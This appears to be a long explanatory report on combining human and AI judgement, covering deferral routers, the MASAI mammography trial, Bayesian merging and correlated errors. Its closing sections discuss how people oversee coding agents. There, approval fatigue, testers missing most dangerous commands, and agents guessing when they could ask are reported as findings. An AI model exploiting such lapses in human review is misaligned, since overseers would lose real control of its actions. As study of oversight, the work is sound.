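A perfect router leaves the routine cases to the AI and sends the unusual ones to people, who review only a fifth of the cases. This gives 760 + 160 = 920 right answers, which is synergy because it is 40 more than the AI gets alone and 56 more than people get alone.

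Real routers misplace some cases. Sending a routine case to a person lowers the chance of a right answer by 7 percentage points, and leaving an unusual one with the AI lowers it by 20. If the router misplaces a share m of each group, the expected total is:

920 − m × (800 × 0.07 + 200 × 0.20) = 920 − 96m

With 20% of cases misplaced, the total is about 901, so roughly half the gain over the AI alone is lost, and with about 42% misplaced, all of it is. Misplaced cases also reduce the saving in labour. At 20%, people review 320 cases instead of 200, and the AI would have done better on the 160 that are routine.

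The hospital may also lack the staff to review every unusual case. With time for only 100 reviews, even a perfect router would bring the total to just 900 right answers, because each unusual case it defers adds 0.2 right answers on average. When reviews are limited, the router should defer the cases where a person's advantage over the AI is largest. These are not always the cases where the AI is least confident, since people may find some of those just as hard.

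### Routing fact-checks

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested routing by confidence in fact-checking a chatbot's statements, a job that AI developers often give to people. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. High-quality human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

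Workers recruited online checked the same sentences without help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among the five or six people who typically checked each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers then let the AI decide whenever its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote for the other 280 sentences:

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with low AI confidence |
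|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Routing by AI confidence | 89.3% | 71.3% (people decide) |

People also found the uncertain sentences harder, but their accuracy fell by only 9 points, compared with 27 for the AI. Routing therefore did better than either alone, even though people were clearly less accurate than the AI overall. It got about 30 more sentences right than the AI alone, a small but statistically significant gain. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which slightly inflates it, but routing also beat the AI at a range of other cut-offs.

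They then tried giving people help with the uncertain sentences. The total rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when people saw the AI's search results and quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. Fuller help brought no significant gain, since people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to follow it when it was wrong. In a simultaneous comparison, individuals who saw the quotations were right about 73.3% of the uncertain sentences, against 69.3% for those without help, so the quotations probably did help. But practice may account for some of the increase in the total, because the 91.3% came from a later round, and many of the workers may have had more practice by then.

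### What the router can't see

A router can assign a case correctly only if something in the data indicates whether the AI or the person will do better. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the router's estimates must be fine-grained enough to identify the cases where each does better, and that this gets harder as the person becomes more expert. If the person relies on information that the system can't observe, the router will probably keep making avoidable mistakes however much it learns from past cases.

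For example, suppose the software is right for 85% of a group of patients who look alike in its records. The doctor has treated half of them for years and is right for 98% of those, but for only 60% of the others. Her average is 79%, so the router leaves the whole group with the software. If the router could send her just the patients she knows, the share of correct decisions would rise from 85% to 91.5%.

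Giving the router more data, such as which doctor has seen which patient, would help here but can't solve the problem in general. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a router with a full description of when each partner is right could make the predictions itself, so there would be no need for a team. The hospital could instead let the doctor claim patients from the software's list, but reading the list would take some of the time that deferral was supposed to save.

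### When reviewers fall behind

The limit of 100 reviews in the example was fixed, but real reviewers are busier at some hours than others, and deferred cases pile up. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, have the system raise or lower its cut-off according to the length of the queue. It defers a case if the AI's estimated accuracy is below:

cut-off = 1 − M / c

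Here c is the loss from a wrong answer, and M is the loss from adding one more case to the queue, including the reviewer's time and any delay to later cases. Suppose c is 10. If M is 1 when the queue is empty, the system defers cases where the AI's accuracy is below 90%. If M rises to 4 when the queue is long, it defers only those below 60%. Reviewers then spend busy periods on the cases the AI is most likely to get wrong, but the system lets through more of the AI's mistakes.

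The system also has to learn how accurate the AI is at each level of confidence, but it gets the right answer only for cases it defers, and only after a reviewer has handled them. If the AI happens to be right in the first three reviewed cases at some level, a naive system will estimate its accuracy there at 100% and stop deferring such cases. It then gets no more reviews that could correct the estimate.

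Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate that rises as evidence builds up. In a run of 50,000 cases, their formula treats three right answers out of three as an accuracy of about 1%, and 100 out of 100 as about 88%. The system therefore sends many cases to reviewers at first, unless the queue is too long. In tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account greatly reduced costs when reviewers fell behind and made no difference when they kept up. But the queue was simulated, and the method assumes that reviewers are always right, which the DeepMind study shows can be far from true.

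When there are several reviewers, the router also has to choose among them. *MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) describes a system for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, that first decides whether to defer and then picks one of the specialists available for that patient. Training limits total deferrals, counts a missed case as worse than a false alarm, and discourages the router from sending nearly everything to the same specialist. On 899 test images from three collections, the system substantially reduced the penalty for mistakes compared with the AI alone. But only one collection contained ophthalmologists' own diagnoses, so the test is weaker evidence of how the router would handle real specialists.

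### When reviewers' skill changes

Most routers treat people as equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Such changes can make a good router harmful. Suppose people's accuracy on the 200 unusual cases in the thousand-case example falls from 80% to 55%. If the router still sends them all 200, people and the AI together get 870 cases right, ten fewer than the AI alone.

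Mou and colleagues' remedy is a router that assigns each new case based on the case itself, a running summary of earlier ones and whether the person's last checked answer was right. It can learn from past sequences that someone tends to tire during the morning and recover after lunch, and it gives the AI more cases when the person's accuracy is likely to be low. It outperformed ordinary routers at classifying everyday images, diagnosing chest X-rays and detecting hate speech. All three tests used simulated people, although for the everyday images their accuracy followed curves taken from real annotators.

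The method depends on someone checking the person's answers, at least sometimes. Mou and colleagues tested it with late, wrong and missing feedback, but in breast screening feedback can take years. A hospital could shorten the wait by mixing old scans with known outcomes into the day's work. These scans would also help show whether a tired radiologist has recovered, since there is no new evidence of this once the router stops sending her cases.

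People can also get better. Between the first and last rounds of the DeepMind study, unaided workers' individual accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing was still more accurate than either the AI or people alone, at 90.3%, but the quotations no longer helped significantly, and help that included the AI's verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers need to keep adjusting the help as people's skills change. The cut-off needs adjusting too, because people who have improved may deserve a larger share of the cases.

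### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial, the first completed randomized trial of AI in breast screening, used software to route each mammogram to either one or two radiologists, who still made the decision in every case.

From April 2021 to December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software was set to give about a tenth of mammograms a 10, but only 7.2% received it.

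The radiologists also got advice from the software. They could see the risk score from the start, and after reading a scan themselves, they could turn on marks showing suspicious areas if it scored 8 or more. They were told to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they often overrode the software.

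The trial's main results come from two papers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues' *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025) and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026):

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
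|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with almost no increase in false alarms. Their hours may have fallen by less, because the scans that still get two readings may take longer than average. In the interim results that Sánchez describes, which cover the first 80,033 women, the difference in detection was smaller, at 6.1 per 1,000 against 5.1. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become better at using the AI, although chance could also explain the change.

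Routing alone is unlikely to explain the extra cancers, since removing a second reader doesn't help the first one find more. The scores and marks are a more likely cause. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more alert on high-risk scans and slower to recall women with low-risk ones. The trial tested routing, scores and marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But it is strong evidence that a hospital can drop most second readings without finding fewer cancers, if the remaining radiologist has this kind of help.

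The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screen and before the next one, or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. It did not establish a decrease. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction, but the difference was 11 cancers and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

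These results don't show that software could safely clear the low-risk scans alone. Of the 1,110 women recalled in the AI group, 169 were recalled because of symptoms they had reported, and software that scores only the images would not have that information. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing radiologists with AI. The trial also took place in one country, with one make of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. A larger trial began in England in November 2026, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

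Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, and it is still unclear how much finding the extra ones matters. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after those two years or never caused harm. Finding cancers early may save lives if they would have surfaced later, but it leads to needless treatment if they would never have caused harm.

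The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on whether the AI mostly found dangerous cancers early. The AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers (those that haven't spread into surrounding tissue) than the comparison group, and these are the most likely to be harmless. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the comparison group. Later screening rounds should help to settle the question, because if the AI did mostly find dangerous cancers early, fewer should turn up among the same women in future.

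## Combining separate human and AI judgements

Deferral gives each case to either the AI or a person, so the other's information about the case goes unused. Alternatively, both can judge the same case separately, and a formula can combine their answers. For example, a radiologist records "normal" or "abnormal" without seeing the software's result, the software estimates the probability of an abnormality, and the formula turns the two into a decision.

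With AI advice, by contrast, the person sees the AI's answer before settling on her own. If she agrees with it, nobody can tell whether she reached the same answer independently or followed the AI. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who saw AI advice corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong first diagnoses but sometimes abandoned correct ones. Advice can also have too little effect. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, in which those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, so those who had it made little use of what it could contribute, whereas a formula would have given its answers a fixed weight.

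### The Bayesian rule

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, give a simple way to do the merging. The AI supplies a probability for each possible answer. The person supplies only an answer, because people are slow to state their confidence and often misjudge it. But past cases show how often this person gives each response when a particular answer is true. For each possible answer y, the rule multiplies the AI's probability by how often the person gives her response h when y is true, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

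merged P(y) = P_AI(y) × P(h | y) / (sum of the same product over all answers)

Suppose the software gives a scan a 70% chance of being abnormal and the radiologist says "normal":

| True state | AI's probability | How often she says "normal" | Product | Merged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 70% | 20% | 0.14 | 34% |
| Normal | 30% | 90% | 0.27 | 66% |

The merged answer is "normal". She says "abnormal" for 80% of abnormal scans and 10% of normal ones. If she had said "abnormal" here, the products would be 0.56 and 0.03, and the merged probability of "abnormal" would be about 95%.

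The rule also determines which judgement prevails when the two disagree. The software outweighs this radiologist's "normal" only if it puts the chance of an abnormality above 82%, and her "abnormal" only if it puts that chance below 11%. Her "abnormal" is harder to overturn because she raises few false alarms but misses a fifth of abnormal scans.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of images that people had already labelled. On everyday images, the merged answers were wrong 2.85% of the time, compared with 4.62% for a person and 6.10% for the AI. On images blurred with noise, the figures were 6.62%, 9.99% and 11.1%. The AI therefore helped people who were more accurate than it was. Ten images with known answers were enough to set up the rule, far fewer than most routers need.

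These gains depend on the AI's probabilities being well calibrated. If the AI is overconfident, the combined judgement follows its answer in nearly every disagreement, and if it is underconfident, the combined judgement follows the person's. Two AIs that are equally accurate alone can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are when combined with a person. When the researchers used only the AI's answers, without its probabilities, they got no useful combination on the everyday images.

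The rule treats the radiologist's answer much more crudely than the software's. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that merging can keep what the AI's probabilities express but generally loses part of what the person knows, because a single word replaces her whole judgement. For example, the 20% and 90% in the table may combine two kinds of "normal":

| Her answer | Share of abnormal scans | Share of normal scans | Merged probability of "abnormal" |
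|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal", and sure | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| "Normal", but doubtful | 15% | 30% | 54% |
| "Normal", confidence unknown | 20% | 90% | 34% |

If the formula took her doubt into account, it would classify the scan as abnormal. Asking her to choose between "sure" and "doubtful" would recover some of this information, if she uses the words consistently. Another option is to ask several readers about the same case, since knowing that four out of six answered "normal" is more informative than a single reader's answer.

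### Why shared mistakes undo the gain

The Bayesian rule assumes that, among scans with the same true answer, the radiologist's response is unrelated to the software's. But a harmless shadow that looks like a tumour may fool them both. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the standard formula for how often this happens. If the person is wrong in a share e of cases, the AI in a share f, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, then:

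P(both wrong) = e × f + ρ × √(e(1 − e) × f(1 − f))

Suppose both are right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question:

| Correlation of mistakes | Both wrong | They disagree | Accuracy if the right one always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 88% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The last column is an upper limit. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves that no rule that picks one of the two answers can beat it, and that averaging the two probabilities doesn't help on yes-or-no questions. Synergy is still possible because it only requires beating 80%, but the possible gain shrinks quickly as the human and the AI share more mistakes.

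Shared evidence also makes the merged answer too confident. If the radiologist says "abnormal" because of the same shadow that led the software to its 70%, her agreement adds no new evidence, and the chance is still 70%. But the rule counts the shadow twice and gives 95%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this double counting distorts the result even if the AI makes perfect use of the image. When they repeated the test on noisy images, the best-calibrated AI never produced the best merged answers. It did produce them in a test on skin lesions, where the AI had only the image and a simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. As AI gets better at reading the image, a person therefore contributes most through information that the AI doesn't have.

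People and AI seem to make different mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, compared them on 4,800 noisy images and estimated the correlation between their underlying scores for each answer. It was about 0.4 between a person and an AI, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two AIs. A second opinion therefore added more new information when it came from the other kind of judge.

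### When synergy is possible

Steyvers and colleagues also derived how much a pair can gain. They describe each partner by an ability, which is how far its score for the right answer stands above its score for a wrong one, relative to the random variation in its scores. If the abilities are a and b and the correlation between scores is ρ, the merged ability is:

r = √((a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²))

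On a yes-or-no question, an ability of 2 means about 92% accuracy and an ability of 1 means 76%. If both partners report their full scores, the formula gives these merged accuracies:

| Correlation of scores | Partners at 92% and 92% | Partners at 92% and 76% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 94.3% |
| 0.2 | 96.6% | 93.0% |
| 0.4 | 95.5% | 92.3% |
| 0.5 | 94.9% | 92.1% |

With unequal partners, the gain disappears when the correlation reaches the weaker ability divided by the stronger one, here 1/2. Above that point, the formula gives a gain again only if the team counts the weaker partner's score *against* the answer it favours, to cancel the noise they share. Few hospitals would want to use a radiologist this way. At the correlation of 0.4 found for people and AI, two equal partners gain more than three points, while the unequal pair gains about a tenth of a point. A large gap in ability can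 therefore prevent a useful gain even when the partners make mostly different mistakes.

Guo and colleagues claim that no rule based on the partners' answers and confidence can produce synergy when the correlation between their mistakes is above a certain threshold. Their general point about correlation is sound, but the threshold is unreliable. For two partners who are each right 75% of the time, their text implies a threshold of about 0.75, while their formula gives 2.25, which rules nothing out because a correlation can't exceed 1. They describe the formula as an approximation for partners who do little better than guess. In Steyvers and colleagues' model, two equally able partners gain from combining their judgements at any correlation below 1.

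Accuracy and correlation still leave out self-knowledge, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. Without it, a disagreement on a yes-or-no question is hard to settle. A weighted vote between two partners can't produce synergy, because the one with more weight wins every time. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into an exact condition. Provided the team keeps every answer on which the partners agree, it achieves synergy if and only if it passes two tests:

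- When it sides with the person against the AI, it is right more often than wrong.
- When it sides with the AI against the person, it is right more often than wrong.

Campagner and colleagues checked seven sets of medical decisions and found synergy in three. All seven came from studies of AI advice, but the condition for synergy is the same however a team reaches its answer: when the human and the AI disagree, the team must be right more often than wrong both when it sides with the human and when it sides with the AI. In a study of knee scans, the final decision matched the radiologist's judgement over the AI's 440 times and was right in only 202 of them. Radiologists with advice were right 77% of the time, and the AI alone 80%. In a study of bowel lesions, the team was right 954 times and wrong 251 times when it sided with the doctor, and right 827 times and wrong 540 times when it sided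 with the AI. The team therefore met the condition, and it scored 80%, compared with 77% for doctors and 73% for the AI.

In all four studies without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the people. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee study suggests a different problem, because the radiologists often overruled the AI but in the wrong cases.

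All these conditions assume that the team knows how good the AI is, which it may not with a new model or an unfamiliar task. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) examine when a person is guaranteed to benefit from an AI if she knows only that its accuracy is above some minimum. If the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, a cautious rule for combining their judgements guarantees an improvement. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee holds only if the AI is informative enough, or the person unreliable enough, to make up for the overlap. Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction when forecasting events and the results of experiments. Telling the models to look for factors that others might miss reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove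 it.

### No free lunch

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that combining human and AI judgements by a fixed rule, such as trusting whichever partner is more confident, is not safe in general. Suppose a person and an AI each give a perfectly calibrated probability on a yes-or-no question, and the rule turns the two probabilities into an answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same partner, it will do worse than the less accurate of the two in some situations.

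The following 200 scans show how this can happen:

| Radiologist's probability of "abnormal" | AI's probability | Scans | Actually abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| 80% | 30% | 20 | 0 |
| 30% | 80% | 20 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 80 | 30 |

Both partners are perfectly calibrated. For example, of the 100 scans that the radiologist rates 80% likely to be abnormal, exactly 80 are. Each partner alone classifies 150 of the 200 scans correctly, or 75%. But when they disagree, the more confident one always labels the scan abnormal and is always wrong, so following the more confident partner gets only 130 right, or 65%. Averaging the probabilities gives the same result, as does the Bayesian rule, which accounts for how the radiologist behaves but not for how her mistakes relate to the AI's.

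A rule, learned from past cases, that disagreement means "normal" would get 170 right, or 85%. Peng and colleagues conclude that a team needs either independent judgements or records of how both partners did on the same cases. A hospital can't guarantee independence, so it should collect those records before relying on a formula. The only exception is when a calibrated partner gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which is always safe to follow. This supports a simple arrangement in which one partner decides and the other overrides only obvious errors.

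### Mixed groups in medical diagnosis

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of merging human and AI judgements on open questions, which have thousands of possible answers. It used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 responses from physicians, all taken from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each to rank its five most likely diagnoses.

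The software first matched different names for the same disease. It then gave each diagnosis points equal to 1 divided by its place on the list, multiplied by a weight based on how accurate the source had been on other cases. Suppose a physician lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, a model lists the clot and then heart failure, and both have a weight of 1. Pneumonia gets 1 point, the clot gets 1/2 + 1 = 1.5, and heart failure gets 1/2, so the clot ranks first.

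Four of the five models beat the average physician, and all five combined beat 85% of physicians. Yet adding a single physician improved every model. For a group of physicians, swapping one member for either of the two best models also improved the results. The reason was that physicians and models missed different cases:

| Who missed the diagnosis | Share of cases missed | Who listed it anyway | Share of those misses |
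|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 49% | A model | 31–51% |
| A model | 34–54% | One physician | 30–38% |
| A model | 34–54% | Five physicians together | 55–65% |
| Five physicians together | 22% | A model | 17–32% |

The ranges cover the five models. Answers to open questions are easier to combine. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, but wrong diagnoses can be spread across tens of thousands of diseases, so the right one tends to collect the most points. The models often gave the same wrong diagnosis, so their errors were less spread out.

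The gains in a clinic would probably be smaller. The platform's editors may prefer instructive cases to very common or very difficult ones, and Zöller and colleagues treat their results as an upper estimate. The study's models are also old. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reports that a language model outperformed physicians in every experiment, including second opinions on real emergency patients. In Zöller and colleagues' study, physicians added least to the best model, so they would probably add less to today's models.

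A later test outside medicine also found gains from a weaker human partner. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) had neuroscientists and three language models choose between a study's real summary and a version with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate, but adding a person improved every team of models, and a person helped a model more than a second model did. When the researchers ignored how confident each partner was, teams with a person no longer reliably did better. They deliberately chose models and questions with only a modest gap between people and AI, and they warn that a vastly better AI could end the benefit.

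### Who makes the decision

The radiologist in the Bayesian example is in the loop in the strict sense, since the formula can't run without her answer. But she can't overrule a result she believes is wrong. If the software estimates an 85% chance of an abnormality, the formula classifies the scan as abnormal whatever she answers. She may still have to explain the result to the patient.

Kerrigan and colleagues warn that merging people's answers with a model's without showing them how could reduce their trust and autonomy and lead them to disengage. Disengagement would also harm accuracy. The rule relies on a record of how the radiologist answered when her answers mattered. If she stops trying because she expects to be overruled, the record will overstate how accurate she now is.

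The objection is weaker for narrow questions of fact. In European breast screening, a radiologist already shares the decision with a second reader and can be overruled. If a formula finds more cancers with no more false alarms, giving up sole control over whether a scan looks abnormal seems reasonable. The objection is stronger for choices such as treatment, where a patient's wishes matter and the formula doesn't account for them. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) adds that synergy measures only relative accuracy. A team can achieve it while making more mistakes for one group of patients, making it less clear who is accountable, or requiring more effort than the gain justifies.

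*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why people should be involved at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons, if they could do as well by always following the AI. When combining human and AI judgements is more accurate than using either alone, that gain is reason enough. If AI improves until the gain disappears, only the ethical and legal reasons remain. These usually call for a person who can make the decision, and a formula that combines the judgements doesn't allow that.

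Hospitals could restore that power by showing the merged result to the physician responsible, as Zöller and colleagues suggest. The result then becomes advice again, with the usual risk of over-reliance. They also mention asking a second physician only when the first disagrees with the AI. If both physicians and the AI are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make unrelated mistakes, 32% of cases need the second physician, and accuracy rises to about 90%. The second physician settles every disputed case, but in 4% of cases the first physician and the AI make the same mistake and nobody checks it.

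## Directing and approving the work of AI agents

A formula can combine a radiologist's answer with her software's because both are answers to the same question about the same scan. An AI agent, by contrast, makes choices over many steps, and nobody listed those choices in advance. A person who works with an agent is therefore more like a manager than a second reader. They set the work, deal with problems as they come up and answer for the result.

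*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults. The teacher checks the agent's price against the aquarium's website and the budget, then tells the agent to buy the tickets. On arrival, the school owes a surcharge because the agent had wrongly assumed that all the children lived in the state. A more capable agent could make the same mistake, since the request didn't mention where the children lived.

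Ordinary mistakes also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, it finishes 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. A person who checked every step would catch more of these errors but lose most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### From the goal to the result

People can control an agent's work at five points, and in principle the teacher could have prevented the surcharge at any of them.

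When she states the goal, she needs to know which facts about her situation affect the outcome. She gave the children's ages because she expected youth tickets to cost less, but she didn't know that residency mattered too. Nobody can list every such fact, so a goal always leaves the agent some decisions to make. Leading AI companies still seem to set the largest goals themselves. According to *rTaste* (2026), a paper on agents' research judgement, the research organization METR assessed four of these companies and found no evidence that any relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

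Many agents can propose a plan before they start. To judge the plan, the person needs to know whether it suits her purpose and which choices it leaves open. Changing it is easy at this stage because the agent hasn't done any work. But a plan to "find the group rate and add six adult tickets" would have looked fine to the teacher. An agent with a good plan may also still act badly, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

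During the work, the agent may ask questions, such as whether the children are all residents. The person then has to supply what the agent can't know and understand what depends on the answer. But agents seldom ask for clarification. In SWE-chat (2026), a collection of about 18,000 coding sessions from public software projects, they did so in 3.4% of the turns analysed, while users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7%. Some of those corrections will have been for bugs that no question could have prevented, but the gap suggests that agents often guess when they could ask.

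Asking people more questions would take more of their time, which is already scarce. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's study of its own staff. Interactive sessions with Claude were idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person to answer. One engineer compared the work to babysitting, because a child who wants a juice box opened sounds as alarmed as one with a cut finger.

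Watching the agent instead doesn't work well. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched for errors, and one caught an agent looking in the wrong folder, but most found the running record of the agent's reasoning too dense to follow. The researchers then built a side panel that lists decisions the agent has made without asking. In a test with 16 people, the panel helped them notice gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished work. It also took more mental effort to use, especially when its suggestions were about steps too far ahead.

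Before a risky action, the person needs to know what it will affect, whether anyone can undo it and whether the task requires it. In the teacher's case, the risky action was the purchase. The problem wasn't the price, which she had checked carefully.

To review an agent's work, a person needs to know what it should achieve and which choices lie behind it. The result may not show how the agent produced it. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) points out that a clean set of code changes doesn't show whether the agent also read files outside the project or used the network. It cites a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Agents may also write more than people have time to read. According to Fortin's summary, even Anthropic's non-technical staff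 would need more than half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

### Who makes which decisions

The largest study of this division of labour is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

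A typical session had about four exchanges. Claude responded to each instruction with around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. It took about eight actions per instruction when users made most of the execution decisions themselves, and about 16 when they left most of both the planning and execution decisions to Claude.

People who knew the subject could delegate more. Each instruction from a novice led Claude to take about 5 actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. Expertise meant knowing the task rather than knowing how to program. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can tell Claude which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time. The figure was 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher, so a working knowledge brought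 most of the benefit. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

These comparisons control for the type and estimated value of the task, but experts may still differ from novices in other ways. The researchers also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. A transcript may not show whether a user who settled on a plan thought of it or took it from the agent, so the 70% could overstate people's independence.

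According to a figure published by Google DeepMind, about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The figure covers any human part, large or small, so it doesn't conflict with a finding that agents make most of the detailed choices. People's share of the writing is shrinking quickly. In SWE-chat, the proportion of sessions in which agents wrote at least 99% of the code developers kept rose from 18.3% in February 2026 to 52.6% in early September.

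### Why approval becomes routine

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to an earlier Anthropic figure cited in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. By August 2026, the share had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

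The useful measure of human review is how many dangerous commands people stop. A high approval rate doesn't prove that they are careless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves 99%. A reviewer who refuses 30 commands at random approves 97% and stops an average of 0.3 dangerous commands.

Hyrax reports that in a test by Anthropic, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is good evidence of fatigue, but even fresh testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. They may not have recognized the danger, or may not have expected any. Breaks would reduce fatigue but do little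 about these other possible causes.

Anthropic responded by making the classifier the default for most individual and team plans. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Having people check every command as well would add little. If their catches were unrelated to the classifier's, the two together would stop about 90.5% of dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. Anthropic says that users of the automatic mode on business plans complete about 25% more batches of code changes. However, it has a commercial interest in that result, and the users who chose the mode may already have been busier.

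Another option is to have people approve only the actions that nobody can undo. According to the software vendor Darwin AI, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Someone who approved only those would get one request for every 125 actions, or roughly one every three sessions at the pace of the Claude Code study. This relies on people noticing mistakes in the other 124 while they can still reverse them, for example before the backup of a deleted file expires.

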